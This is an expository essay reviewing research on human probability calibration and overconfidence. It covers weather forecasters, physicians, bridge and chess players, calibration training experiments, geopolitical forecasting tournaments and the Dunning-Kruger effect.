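The two forecasters who chose the width of their temperature ranges were close to calibrated, even though they did not normally issue this kind of forecast. The two who had to name a probability were overconfident by 14 points on both ranges, too large a gap to attribute to chance in 122 forecasts. Their medians missed the actual temperature by 3.6°F on average, compared with about 4.0°F for the other pair, so worse forecasting does not explain their overconfidence.

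For the narrower ranges, one pair of forecasters chose the width themselves. Their 50% ranges averaged 6.2°F and contained the temperature 45% of the time. The other pair's ranges were 5°F wide and contained it about as often, 46% of the time, but that pair had put the chance at 60%. With only two forecasters using each method, the difference in stated probability may come from the people rather than the method.

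The two overconfident forecasters were poorly calibrated, but they could still discriminate between good forecasts and bad ones. When they gave a 5°F range a probability of 80% or more, the temperature fell inside it 16 times out of 17. When they gave 40% or less, it did so 5 times out of 25. Murphy and Winkler also note that these ranges, though too narrow, were not as far off as those in many experiments with non-experts, which they attribute to the forecasters' knowledge of the weather.

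In St. Louis, 14 forecasters estimated four things about the same rain: the average probability for the area, the probability at each of five gauges, the fraction of the area they expected to get rain, and the probability of rain somewhere in the area. The average probability and the expected fraction have to be equal. If each of 20 gauges has a 30% chance of rain, on average six of them, or 30%, will get it. The forecasters gave the same number for both about 93% of the time.

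The forecasters had trouble with the last question, the probability of rain somewhere in the area. It can't be lower than the probability of rain at any one gauge inside the area, and it is usually higher. Yet on 59 of 770 occasions the forecasters gave a lower number for the area than they had just given for one of the gauges. On 685 they gave the same number as for the gauge with the highest probability, which is right only if any rain in the area is certain to reach that gauge. They gave a higher number on just 26. Broad winter weather systems may explain many of the ties, but the 59 lower numbers are logically impossible. Murphy and Winkler conclude that the forecasters had misconceptions, most likely about the area probability. Their ordinary work could not have corrected these misconceptions, because the result came from a single official gauge.

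Years of making calibrated rain forecasts therefore helped the forecasters with some related questions but not others. They had not acquired a general feel for probability that they could apply to any weather question.

### Physicians and pneumonia

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (2009, first published in 1981), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead studied physicians as they treated patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability that their patients had pneumonia.

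This result is famous as a case of expert overconfidence, but the other findings are more favourable to the physicians. They responded sensibly to differences in how much the presence or absence of each symptom revealed about the disease. They also appeared to use the base rate (how common pneumonia is among such patients) correctly.

The physicians seem to have been like the two overconfident forecasters in Denver, whose numbers were too high but who could still tell their better forecasts from their worse ones. Other people can correct such estimates if they have a record of them.

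*Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, a further study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, complicates the favourable part of their earlier results. It reports that physicians misused normal findings when they managed patients with acute cough. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to reason from the absence of a problem, and that patients dwell on what feels wrong. A physician may know which absent symptoms are the most reassuring and still give all of them too little weight. That would raise her estimates for every patient, and it could explain some of the overestimation without poor feedback or caution.

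### Bridge players and the case for feedback

*Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (Keren, 1987) offers an explanation of why some experts are calibrated. In bridge, two partners bid for a contract, a promise to win a certain number of tricks, and then the hand is played. After the bidding, Keren asked players to estimate the probability that the contract would succeed. Experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

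Keren's explanation has three conditions. The cases must be related, so that one provides information about the next. The person must get feedback on them and must have practised making this kind of judgement.

Rain forecasting meets all three conditions. Tomorrow's rain is the same sort of event as yesterday's, the gauge shows clearly whether it rained, and forecasters state a probability on every public shift. Temperature forecasting in Denver met the first two conditions, but the forecasters had little practice in giving probabilities for temperature. For the area question in St. Louis, forecasters lacked both practice and clear feedback.

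Amateurs, like experts, see within minutes whether each contract succeeds, so outcome feedback alone can't be enough to produce calibration. Experts have usually played far more hands, and they may also remember them better or group them more usefully. The study can't separate these possibilities or rule out that well-calibrated people are more likely to become expert players.

Physicians in general practice see many similar cases of cough, but they see many other conditions too rarely to learn much from one patient about the next. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013) gave 118 physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 7.2 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder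 ones.

Accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points, while confidence fell by less than one point on the scale. The exact size of the overconfidence is uncertain because a rating of 6.4 is not quite a stated probability of 64%, but on any reasonable reading of the scale, 6.4 is too high for physicians who were right about one time in 17. They barely noticed that they had moved from cases they could often solve to cases they almost never could, which is a more serious failure than the one in the pneumonia study. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, so their misplaced confidence could keep them from discovering their errors. However, four written cases are a small sample of medicine, and a physician at work could examine the patient again the next week.

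### Patients who never come back

Physicians' feedback is worse than forecasters' in that it is selective. Physicians usually learn the correct diagnosis only for the patients they investigate further, whereas a forecaster can check a rain gauge after every forecast, whether it gave a 5% or a 95% chance of rain.

Suppose 1,000 people come to a clinic with a cough, and 50 of them have pneumonia. The physician sends the 200 most likely to have it for an X-ray, which finds 40 of the 50 cases. She sends the other 800 home, including ten with pneumonia. Three of the ten get worse and return, and seven recover on their own or go to a different hospital. She knows of three missed cases among the 800, but she actually missed ten. Unless she learns what happened to the other seven, she can't correct her count, however carefully she reviews the cases she knows about.

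This example is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation. The missing patients make pneumonia look rarer than it is among people the physician sends home, so they should lead her to estimate too low. She also gets X-rays for the patients she considers most likely to be ill, and those results would most clearly show that her high estimates were wrong. If she gives these patients a 60% chance of pneumonia and one X-ray in five shows it, she is seeing evidence that her estimates are too high.

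To use that evidence, she would need to have written down the 60% and compare it with the results of many cases. Physicians do not ordinarily do this, so they learn how individual patients fared without learning how well calibrated their estimates are. Laboratory training deliberately provides the missing tally. Selective feedback can also raise physicians' estimates of pneumonia when they treat without an X-ray. Most people with a cough get better, so a physician who prescribes antibiotics for suspected pneumonia and sees the patient recover may count the diagnosis as correct when the patient had a cold.

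Poor feedback explains well why physicians might fail to correct a wrong estimate, but not as well why the estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### A missed pneumonia and a needless X-ray

Alternatively, physicians may state high probabilities to be on the safe side, because missing a pneumonia is much worse than ordering an X-ray that turns out to be unnecessary. If so, their actual estimates are more accurate than the probabilities they state.

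Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes a forecast's *consistency*, or how well it matches what the forecaster believes, from its *quality*, or how well it matches what happens. A physician who believes a probability is 10% but states 50% fails on consistency, and a researcher who sees only the 50% can't tell whether the physician misstated her belief or held a bad one.

For a forecaster, the Brier score removes any reason to exaggerate. If she believes that the chance of rain is p and states q, her expected score is

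$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what she states, and the second is zero only when she states what she believes. If she believes 10% but says 50%, her expected score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25. The record she learns from therefore also rewards her for honesty. Physicians ordinarily have no such score, so the contrast between the professions reflects a difference in incentives as well as in feedback.

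But a careful physician can act on a low probability without inflating it. If missing a pneumonia is 19 times as bad as ordering a needless X-ray, she should order the X-ray whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 1 in 20. If she also raised her estimate, she would count the harm of a missed pneumonia twice.

Physicians seem to build at least some of their caution into the threshold for acting. Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, reports that most physicians appeared to have a cutoff probability above which they acted as though the patient had pneumonia. The cutoffs varied widely. Some physicians may have feared a missed case more than others did. Physicians may also have used the numbers differently. A physician who believes the probability is 4%, says 40% and acts above 50% will make the same decision about an X-ray as one who says 4% and acts above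 5%. A fair test of whether caution inflates the estimates would be to check whether the physicians with the most inflated numbers also have the highest cutoffs.

Two results suggest that caution is not the whole explanation. Physicians in the experiment by Meyer and colleagues were overconfident about hypothetical patients, whom a mistake could not harm. (They were rating their confidence in a diagnosis they had chosen, though, rather than the probability of one dangerous disease.) In Denver, two forecasters overstated their probabilities by 14 points with no obvious reason to be cautious. Skilled people can overestimate probabilities on an unfamiliar kind of question simply because they lack practice. Lack of practice seems the most likely explanation for much of the physicians' error too, with caution adding to it in the case of pneumonia.

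### Cheap errors and expensive ones

A wrong weather forecast usually does little harm, and by the next morning the forecaster has a new result and can predict again. A physician's error can kill a patient. Yet the evidence suggests that forecasters are better calibrated than physicians, the opposite of what one would expect if people learned the limits of their competence from serious errors. Forecasters also have clearer results, practice with numbers and a score that rewards candour. The comparison shows that high stakes don't make up for the lack of these advantages, though it can't show that high stakes make calibration worse.

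High stakes can also make feedback less informative. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can wait to see whether it rains, and her forecast won't affect the outcome. A physician who suspects pneumonia usually has to treat the patient before seeing how the illness would develop. If the patient recovers, the recovery looks the same whether or not the diagnosis was right.

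## Training people to be calibrated

Testing people before and after giving some of them calibration feedback isolates the effect of feedback better than comparing forecasters with physicians does. In most such experiments, wrong answers have little or no consequence for participants, so the results also show how much people can learn about their limits from harmless errors.

### Eleven sessions, one lesson

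In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people over 11 sessions. In each session, the trainees answered 200 general-knowledge questions, choosing between two possible answers and stating the probability that their choice was right. After each session, they received a graph of their calibration and several scores, including the Brier score, and discussed them with an experimenter for 5 to 10 minutes.

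The trainees improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The next ten sessions, with 2,000 more judgements, added very little. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff saw the same pattern in a second experiment, which cut the training to three sessions. About a third of the people in the two experiments already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

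The improvement carried over modestly to several related kinds of probability judgement but not at all to two others. The trainees apparently did not realize on their own that the unfamiliar tasks needed the same adjustment. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wrote that they did not fully understand why the training had worked so well or why it sometimes failed to transfer.

The trainees learned quickly, which suggests that they learned to adjust the confidence they reported rather than to recognize where they were weak. A single graph can show a person that the answers she gives with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, and she can immediately start saying 90% less often. Finding out that she is weak on rivers and strong on composers would take longer, and she would need to know which questions she had got wrong. In the long version of the training, the researchers never told people the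 correct answer to any question, so the feedback gave them almost no way to learn which topics they were weak on.

In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) also found a sudden improvement. People made 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions. Those who received calibration feedback became better calibrated in one step, between the second and third sessions. Outcome feedback did very little, and feedback on discrimination helped hardly more, presumably because a low discrimination score doesn't indicate which team will win.

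### The trainees a year later

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) retested 15 of their former trainees after three months to a year to see whether the training had lasted. They compared the trainees with 12 untrained people and eight "experts", researchers and assistants who had read the literature on overconfidence. The experts included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves.

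Everyone answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities had more people or which of two events happened first. Each question came down to a pair of numbers, and the researchers called it hard if the numbers were close together and easy if they were far apart. They could then measure whether people's confidence changed with difficulty as much as it should:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{mean confidence on easy}-\text{mean confidence on hard}}{\text{share right on easy}-\text{share right on hard}}$$

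A person scores 1 if her confidence changes exactly as much as her accuracy, and 0 if she is equally confident on both kinds of question.

| Group | Answers right | Overconfidence | Answers given 100% confidence | Share of those right | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.4% | +5.7 points | 22.4% | 85% | 0.37 |
| Trained | 66.7% | −2.9 points | 9.6% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75.0% | −6.8 points | 7.7% | 97% | 0.60 |

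The trainees still claimed certainty much less often than untrained people, and were usually right when they claimed it. But their confidence was no more sensitive to difficulty. Across all the groups, people got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones, a gap of almost 24 points. At a sensitivity of 0.30, confidence is only about 7 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones.

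The trainees had the best calibration scores of the three groups, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that this may have been luck, because the retest happened to be about as hard as the training. People whose confidence barely changes with difficulty will be overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones and about right somewhere in between. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that untrained people's confidence would be about right on a test where they got 78% of the answers right. For the trainees the figure was 63%, close to the 67% they got right in the last round of training. On a much easier test, the trainees would probably have looked badly underconfident.

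The experts, who had studied other people's errors in calibration, were all underconfident. No one had tested them before they took up the subject, but an earlier group of similar researchers and assistants who knew nothing about calibration had been severely overconfident, so the experts had probably overcorrected. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found this moderately encouraging, since it suggests that people can learn from others' mistakes without repeating them.

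The experts' higher sensitivity is harder to explain. To allow for difficulty deliberately, a person would have to notice that she feels fairly sure and, separately, that the question looks hard, and then lower her confidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff scored above average even among the experts, but they had not consciously done this and did not know how they had achieved their scores.

### Feedback about oneself and lessons about art

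Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared feedback about a person's own judgements with teaching about the subject. They showed 84 students with no background in art history 100 slides of artworks, half hard to date and half easy. Each slide came with two possible periods, such as medieval and Renaissance, and the students stated the probability that the work came from the later one. After a break of about 45 minutes, they judged 100 new slides.

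During the break, 29 students each received a graph of their calibration and a few minutes of personal advice, especially to avoid unjustified extreme probabilities. Another 30 heard a half-hour lecture on how to recognise the four periods and practised on 20 of the slides they had already seen. The remaining 25 worked on an unrelated task. In the table, average confidence is the share of correct answers plus the overconfidence that Stone and Opel report.

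| Group | Slides | Right, before and after | Average confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal feedback | Hard | 56.2%, 58.3% | 75.0%, 68.9% |
| Personal feedback | Easy | 72.6%, 74.6% | 76.8%, 72.4% |
| Lecture | Hard | 57.0%, 71.4% | 74.6%, 89.8% |
| Lecture | Easy | 73.9%, 81.1% | 78.0%, 92.3% |
| Neither | Hard | 58.2%, 60.4% | 77.0%, 77.2% |
| Neither | Easy | 74.8%, 79.4% | 79.7%, 81.7% |

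The students who received personal feedback became less confident on both hard and easy slides. This cut their overconfidence on the hard slides from 19 points to 11 and left them slightly underconfident on the easy ones. Their confidence was still only 3.5 points higher on easy slides than on hard ones, although their accuracy was 16 points higher. Their feedback graphs combined all 100 slides, so they could not have shown the students that about four-fifths of their overconfidence came from the hard half.

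The lecture raised confidence by about 15 points on both kinds of slide. On the hard slides, accuracy rose by almost as much, so overconfidence stayed about the same. On the easy slides, accuracy rose by only 7 points, and overconfidence rose from 4 points to 11. Stone and Opel do not consider this irrational. The students knew they had learned something but could not tell how much, and the lecturer had presented the features of each period as fairly firm rules.

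The lecture also improved discrimination, most clearly on the hard slides, but personal feedback did not. Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and discrimination are separate skills that need separate training, but they measured discrimination by how well the students' probabilities separated later artworks from earlier ones. A student who always gives a probability of either 75% or 25% that a work is from the later period may separate the periods quite well. She is also 75% sure of every answer, so her confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. The lecture taught the students about art, but the discrimination scores don't establish that it taught them which slides they were likely to misjudge.

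The benefit of the personal feedback is also uncertain. The students who received it were less overconfident than those who got neither kind of training, but the difference was only just statistically significant on the hard slides and not significant on the easy ones. Because the experimenters had also told these students to avoid extreme numbers, some of the effect may come from that advice rather than the feedback. After the feedback, most of their answers lay between 30% and 70%, while the other two groups used 0% and 100% more than any other number.

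Telling people which answers were right has mixed effects. Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned the answers then became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others stayed overconfident. In an experiment by Stankov and Crawford, telling people the answers on a vocabulary test made them more overconfident. Stone and Opel suggest that outcome feedback works when it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing overall. Five failures were enough in the first experiment, even though they cost the participants nothing, because they came as a surprise.

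### The forecasting tournament

Short laboratory studies can't show whether training helps with questions that matter, or how long any benefit lasts. *Developing expert political judgment*, a paper on training and practice in geopolitical forecasting, notes that many earlier studies relied on students with little reason to master the task, and that many tested them only once, soon after a short lesson.

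The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran a much longer test. Research groups competed in a tournament to forecast world events, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers in one group, the Good Judgment Project, made on 344 questions over three years.

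On average the forecasters put a 65.4% probability on the outcome they thought most likely, and it happened 63.3% of the time. They were therefore overconfident by 2.1 points, although the paper's summary gives 3%. Moore and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which average overconfidence was 9%. The forecasters did worst when they were certain. They gave a probability of 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts and were right in 84% of those, whereas forecasts at 95% came true 90% of the time.

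The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training included advice to start from how often similar events had happened, warnings against overconfidence and excessive caution, and a short quiz with feedback on the forecaster's confidence.

| Condition | Confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
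| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training cut overconfidence by more than half among people working alone. About two-thirds of that reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from better forecasts. The benefit lasted the full forecasting year, about nine months, but the forecasters also saw their Brier scores throughout. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the hour of training from the effect of this feedback.

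Forecasters in their third year were no better calibrated than those in their first, despite having seen hundreds more results. Moore and colleagues report that the forecasters were well calibrated from the outset, but can't fully explain why. The volunteers were unusually well educated and motivated. They also chose which questions to answer, about 65 each on average, and someone working alone who skipped a question got the median score of the others. Like Sosa's hunter choosing his shots, they did best to answer only when they thought their chances were good, so their calibration may have been worse on the questions they skipped.

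Unlike the trainees in the laboratory experiments, the forecasters also discriminated well. Each gave very different probabilities to different questions, and the events they rated more likely happened more often. But when Moore and colleagues asked them to rate their expertise on each question, the ratings predicted neither accuracy nor calibration. The forecasters apparently had a poor sense of how much they knew about a topic, even though they could judge well how likely a particular forecast was to come true. In the second year they rated their own expertise, on average, below the middle of the group, yet they were slightly overconfident in their forecasts.

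Forecasters in the tournament lost very little by being wrong. They earned $150 or $250 a year for taking part, whatever their accuracy, and a bad forecast lowered only their place on a leaderboard. People can evidently be moderately calibrated without suffering painful losses, but the tournament could not show whether larger penalties would have helped.

### Analysts who learned to be less sure

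Companies now sell calibration training. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested one such course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course is online, takes three to four hours, and quizzes people repeatedly, with feedback after each quiz.

One technique in calibration training uses an imaginary bet. An analyst who says she is 80% sure of an answer chooses between winning $1,000 if she is right and spinning a wheel that gives her an 80% chance of $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her estimate, and the wheel's odds to match, until she has no preference. In another technique, she assumes her answer is wrong and thinks of reasons why.

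The analysts took two kinds of test on the populations of large cities about a week before the course and, in most cases, a day or two after it. In one, they judged 20 statements true or false and said how confident they were in each answer. In the other, they gave 20 ranges they were 90% sure contained the right figure. They were underconfident about the true-or-false statements but overconfident about the ranges, which were too narrow. Kelly and Mandel had not expected the two tests to produce opposite errors.

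After the course, the analysts were less confident on both tests. Their ranges became much better calibrated, but their true-or-false judgements became more underconfident, so either test alone would have given a misleading picture of the course. Kelly and Mandel conclude that it mainly made the analysts less confident and did not improve their ability to judge when they were right. The course materials encouraged this by covering overconfidence in much more depth than underconfidence.

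Kelly and Mandel found no correlation between how much analysts improved on one test and how much they improved on the other. We would expect one if the analysts had become better at monitoring their own judgement. This is weaker evidence than the opposite shifts in bias, because a 20-question test measures each person only roughly. Someone who gets 80% right in the long run will typically score about nine points above or below that on a single test. The study also had no untrained group for comparison, so part of the change may have come from taking the tests twice.

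The analysts' lower confidence did transfer from the course, which used questions on many subjects, to questions about city populations. It also transferred to true-or-false statements, where they should have become more confident.

### From general knowledge to petroleum engineering

*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested whether one general course could replace separate training for each profession. The researchers asked 54 students and recent graduates of petroleum engineering to answer questions with ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer. After a first test on general knowledge, the researchers emailed 25 of them a report on their calibration with advice on improving it. Everyone then took another general-knowledge test and a test on petroleum engineering.

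Before training, the 25 trainees gave ranges that contained the right answer 42% of the time. Afterwards, their ranges did so 59% of the time on general knowledge and 50% on petroleum engineering, their own field. The untrained group did just as well on petroleum engineering, which suggests that none of the improvement carried over, although the trainees' before-and-after scores suggest that about half of it did. Babadimas and colleagues firmly conclude only that any transfer was far from complete.

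The trained and untrained groups were not quite comparable, so comparing them does not settle what effect the training had. Before the experiment, 72% of the untrained participants had studied calibration, against 40% of the trainees. The researchers also moved two people who failed a quiz on the training material from the trained group into the untrained one.

Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the trainees did not recognise that the lesson applied to their own field. All three tests had the same format, so if this is right, the trainees missed the similarity only because the subject matter differed. Training on several different tasks may make it easier to see that the lesson applies to all of them. Babadimas and colleagues cite Adams and Adams, who found that practice on a series of tasks improved calibration on a separate one, though by less than on the practised tasks. In a study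 by Bornstein and Zickafoose, training with general-knowledge questions made people less overconfident about their memory as eyewitnesses. But other measures of their calibration and discrimination did not improve, so these people too may simply have become less confident.

### Correcting confidence by the record

If training mostly teaches people to adjust a number, they could calculate the adjustment explicitly. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone who notices that she is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% confident. She might decide to report 65% whenever she feels that way.

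The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush defends this as a general rule of rational belief. When a person knows how often claims she holds at a certain confidence turn out to be true, that rate should become her confidence in the next such claim. In symbols,

$$P\big(q \mid P(q)=x \ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{PR}(q \mid P(q)=x)=y\big)=y$$

where q is the claim, P is the person's confidence and PR is the actual probability that a claim she holds at confidence x is true. With x at 80% and y at 65%, she should hold q at 65%. The rule works in both directions, so someone whose claims at 80% come true 90% of the time should become more confident.

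Suppose a translator recorded 80% confidence in each of 400 sentences she translated, and a reviser found that 260 of them, or 65%, were correct. If she keeps saying 80% for such sentences, her Brier score on them will average 0.65 × 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.64 = 0.25, no better than if she said 50% every time. She can lower the average to 0.2275 by saying 65% instead, even if she doesn't know why she makes mistakes.

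The correction works only as long as she has the same feeling in the same cases. If the record has already made her more cautious, a sentence that used to feel 80% certain may now feel 65% certain. If she still applies the old correction, she will correct twice. The underconfident experts may have done something similar, since they had no figures of their own from which to judge when to stop.

Choosing the right class of cases for the record is harder. Suppose the translator got 210 of 300 sentences right in contracts (70%) and 50 of 100 right in patents (50%). She felt 80% sure of both. Her combined rate of 65% is 5 points too low for her next contract and 15 points too high for her next patent. If she sorts the record by type of work, she can give each type its own probability. This gives her some discrimination that her feeling of confidence did not, provided she chooses categories that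 affect her accuracy.

She could also separate long sentences from short ones, or morning work from evening work. Each division may make the cases in a group more alike, but it also leaves fewer of them. *Takeaways from calibration training*, a forum post about one person's practice, reports that 75% of 63 judgements made with 80% confidence were right. Someone with a true rate of 80% could easily get that result by chance. When the type of question changed, the writer also felt less well calibrated until they had some practice and feedback on the new type.

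Even a large record can mislead if the cases succeed or fail together. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 40% chance of a strike at the port. She expects 90% of her 100 shipments to arrive on time if there is no strike, and 40% if there is one. Her confidence that each shipment will arrive on time should be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. But her record for the season will be close to either 90% or 40%. If the strike happens, she will look badly overconfident even though her estimate was reasonable, and she would be wrong to lower her confidence in next year's shipments to 40% for that reason alone.

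Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, analysed this problem mathematically. If people learn each outcome before they judge the next case, they should always expect to be calibrated. The buyer would notice the first late shipments and lower her confidence in the rest. People who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein still thought the many findings of overconfidence were probably sound, but they doubted that training people to be calibrated was worthwhile.

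A person who enters a new field lacks the record that Roush's rule requires. If the translator accepts her first medical report and feels 80% sure of a sentence, she could correct that to 70%, 50% or 65%, depending on whether she thinks medical reports are like contracts, like patents or like her work as a whole. To choose well, she would already have to know how her skill carries over to medicine. She can start a new record by asking a physician to check her work, but a short record will leave her unsure. If she is right about 13 of the first 20 sentences she feels 80% sure of, her rate is again 65%, but a translator who really was right 80% of the time would get 13 or fewer correct about 9% of the time.

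## Chess players and managers who stay overconfident despite accurate feedback

Tournament chess players have a long record against which to check their confidence. Their federations log every rated game, often for decades, and summarize the results in a single public rating. Most players know their rating, and most think they are better than it indicates.

The managers of a chain of food and beverage stores also get clear feedback, and they have more money at stake than the chess players. They compete for a bonus every quarter and see the full ranking afterwards, yet they expect to do better than their records justify. In both groups, failures are frequent and hard to miss, so a lack of feedback can't explain the overconfidence.

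### How an Elo rating works

Chess players have an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. According to *Playing off the curve*, a study of skill acquisition based on the German federation's records, beginners usually start at around 800 points. An average player has about 1500, an expert more than 2000 and a grandmaster more than 2500.

The difference between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero. Player A's expected score in a game against player B is

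$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. If the ratings are equal, the expected score is 0.5, so each player should take half the points in the long run. A player rated 100 points above her opponent should take 64% of them, and one rated 200 points above should take 76%.

After the game, the federation adjusts each rating:

$$R_{\text{new}}=R_{\text{old}}+K(S-E)$$

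Here S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K determines how much a single game counts. With K at 20, a common value, a player gains 10 points for beating an equally rated opponent and loses 10 for losing to one. Against someone rated 200 points above her, she gains about 15 for a win and loses about 5 for a loss. If she keeps scoring above E, her rating rises until her expected scores match her results. The federation therefore fits its estimate of her strength to her record, roughly as people would do for themselves if they followed Roush's rule.

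### Eighty-nine points too many

*Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,388 rated chess players aged 5 to 88 from 22 countries, with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. The researchers recruited them with help from the US Chess Federation, a chess magazine and a training app, according to Young's (2025) description of the study for the British Psychological Society. Players gave their current official rating, then the rating they believed would reflect their true current ability. They also predicted the results of imaginary ten-game matches against opponents with various ratings.

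On average, the players knew their official ratings but claimed an ability 89 points higher. Against an opponent with the same official rating, a lead of 89 points would give an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-89/400}}\approx 0.625$$

So the average player was in effect claiming 62.5% of the points against an equally rated opponent. Heck and colleagues describe this as outscoring an equal by "nearly 2 to 1", but the Elo formula gives a ratio of 5 to 3, and 2 to 1 would require a rating lead of 120 points. If both players in a ten-game match made this claim, they would expect a total of 12.5 points, although only ten are available.

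UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that average-rated chess players expected to win six games in ten against an equally rated opponent, and weaker players expected to win even more. About 60% of players thought their ratings were too low, roughly four times as many as thought theirs were too high. Another 29%, according to Young, considered their ratings accurate. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, while the highest-rated were calibrated.

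The chess writer Jeremy Silman complained that everyone claims to be stronger than their rating, usually by 200 points, according to a reader's comment on *Calibration in chess* (2011), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. In *Why losers have delusions of grandeur*, Chabris and Simons describe an earlier survey at major tournaments in which 75% of players thought their ratings were too low.

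### Could the players be right?

A rating is based on past results, so it lags behind the strength of a player who is improving quickly. The lag can be considerable for newcomers. *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* reports that ratings on the chess server Lichess can change greatly at first and change less after several hundred games. A teenager who has studied all summer may have good reason to think her rating is too low.

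For someone who plays regularly, though, the lag should be short. Suppose a player is 89 points better than her rating and always plays opponents whose ratings are accurate and equal to hers. With K at 20, she will gain about 20 × 0.125 = 2.5 points per game at first. She will close half the gap in about 24 games, and all but about 5 points of it in 100. Players with 18.8 years of experience have usually had time to play that many. A lag should also leave declining players with ratings that are too high, so some players should claim less than their rating.

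A year after the survey, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed. If their claims had been right on average, roughly half should have reached it once their ratings caught up. The follow-up is a weaker test for players who entered few tournaments that year, because their ratings had little chance to catch up.

Lagging ratings explain the match predictions even less well, because the opponent's rating lags too. If players are generally underrated, an opponent with the same rating is probably underrated as well, so the match is still even. To expect six wins in ten, a player has to believe that she is more underrated than other players with her rating.

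The players may also have interpreted "true ability" as their ability at their best. A rating reflects every game, including those that a player lost because she was tired or ill, so she might be describing what Sosa calls her skill and ignoring her shape. But a ten-game match would include some of her bad days and some of her opponent's good ones. Winning six games in ten corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, not far below the 89 that players claimed. The comparison is rough because the 70 is for average-rated players and the 89 is for everyone. This reading of "true ability" can therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

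### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of the least skilled people to overestimate themselves most. David Dunning and Justin Kruger's four experiments in 1999 tested logical reasoning (twice), grammar and humour. In one, according to Discover magazine, 45 Cornell students answered 20 questions from the law school admissions test. They then rated their own ability, compared themselves with the other students and estimated how many questions they had got right. Across the experiments, people in the bottom quarter tended to overestimate themselves.

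Kruger and Dunning argued that people often need the same knowledge to do a task and to judge whether they have done it well. For example, someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar can't notice when she breaks it.

However, a similar pattern can appear even when everyone judges their own ability correctly. Suppose all the students in a class are equally able, and each correctly expects to answer about 10 of 20 questions. Luck then spreads their scores from 6 to 14. A researcher who sorts them by score will find that the lowest scorers overestimated their scores by four and the highest underestimated theirs by four. This is an example of regression to the mean, which occurs because people with extreme scores have usually had luck in that direction, so their ability is closer to the average than their scores suggest. The researcher has also used the same scores to sort the students and to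 check their estimates, so the same luck affects both.

*How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations* (Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues, 2017) also criticises the usual graph, which divides people into quarters by score and shows the average self-estimate for each. If everyone guessed their percentile at random, the average guess in every quarter would be about 50, while the average actual percentile would be 12.5 in the bottom quarter and 87.5 in the top. The bottom quarter would seem to overestimate by 37.5 points and the top quarter to underestimate by as much. If the random guesses averaged 65 instead, they would be 52.5 points too high at the bottom and 22.5 too low at the top. The graph would then seem to show that low scorers are overconfident and high scorers are modest, even though the guesses were unrelated to ability.

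Nuhfer and colleagues compared the scores of 1,154 people on a science literacy test with their own ratings of how well they could do on it. The self-ratings generally reflected real competence. But experts judged themselves more accurately than novices did, so the results don't refute every version of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

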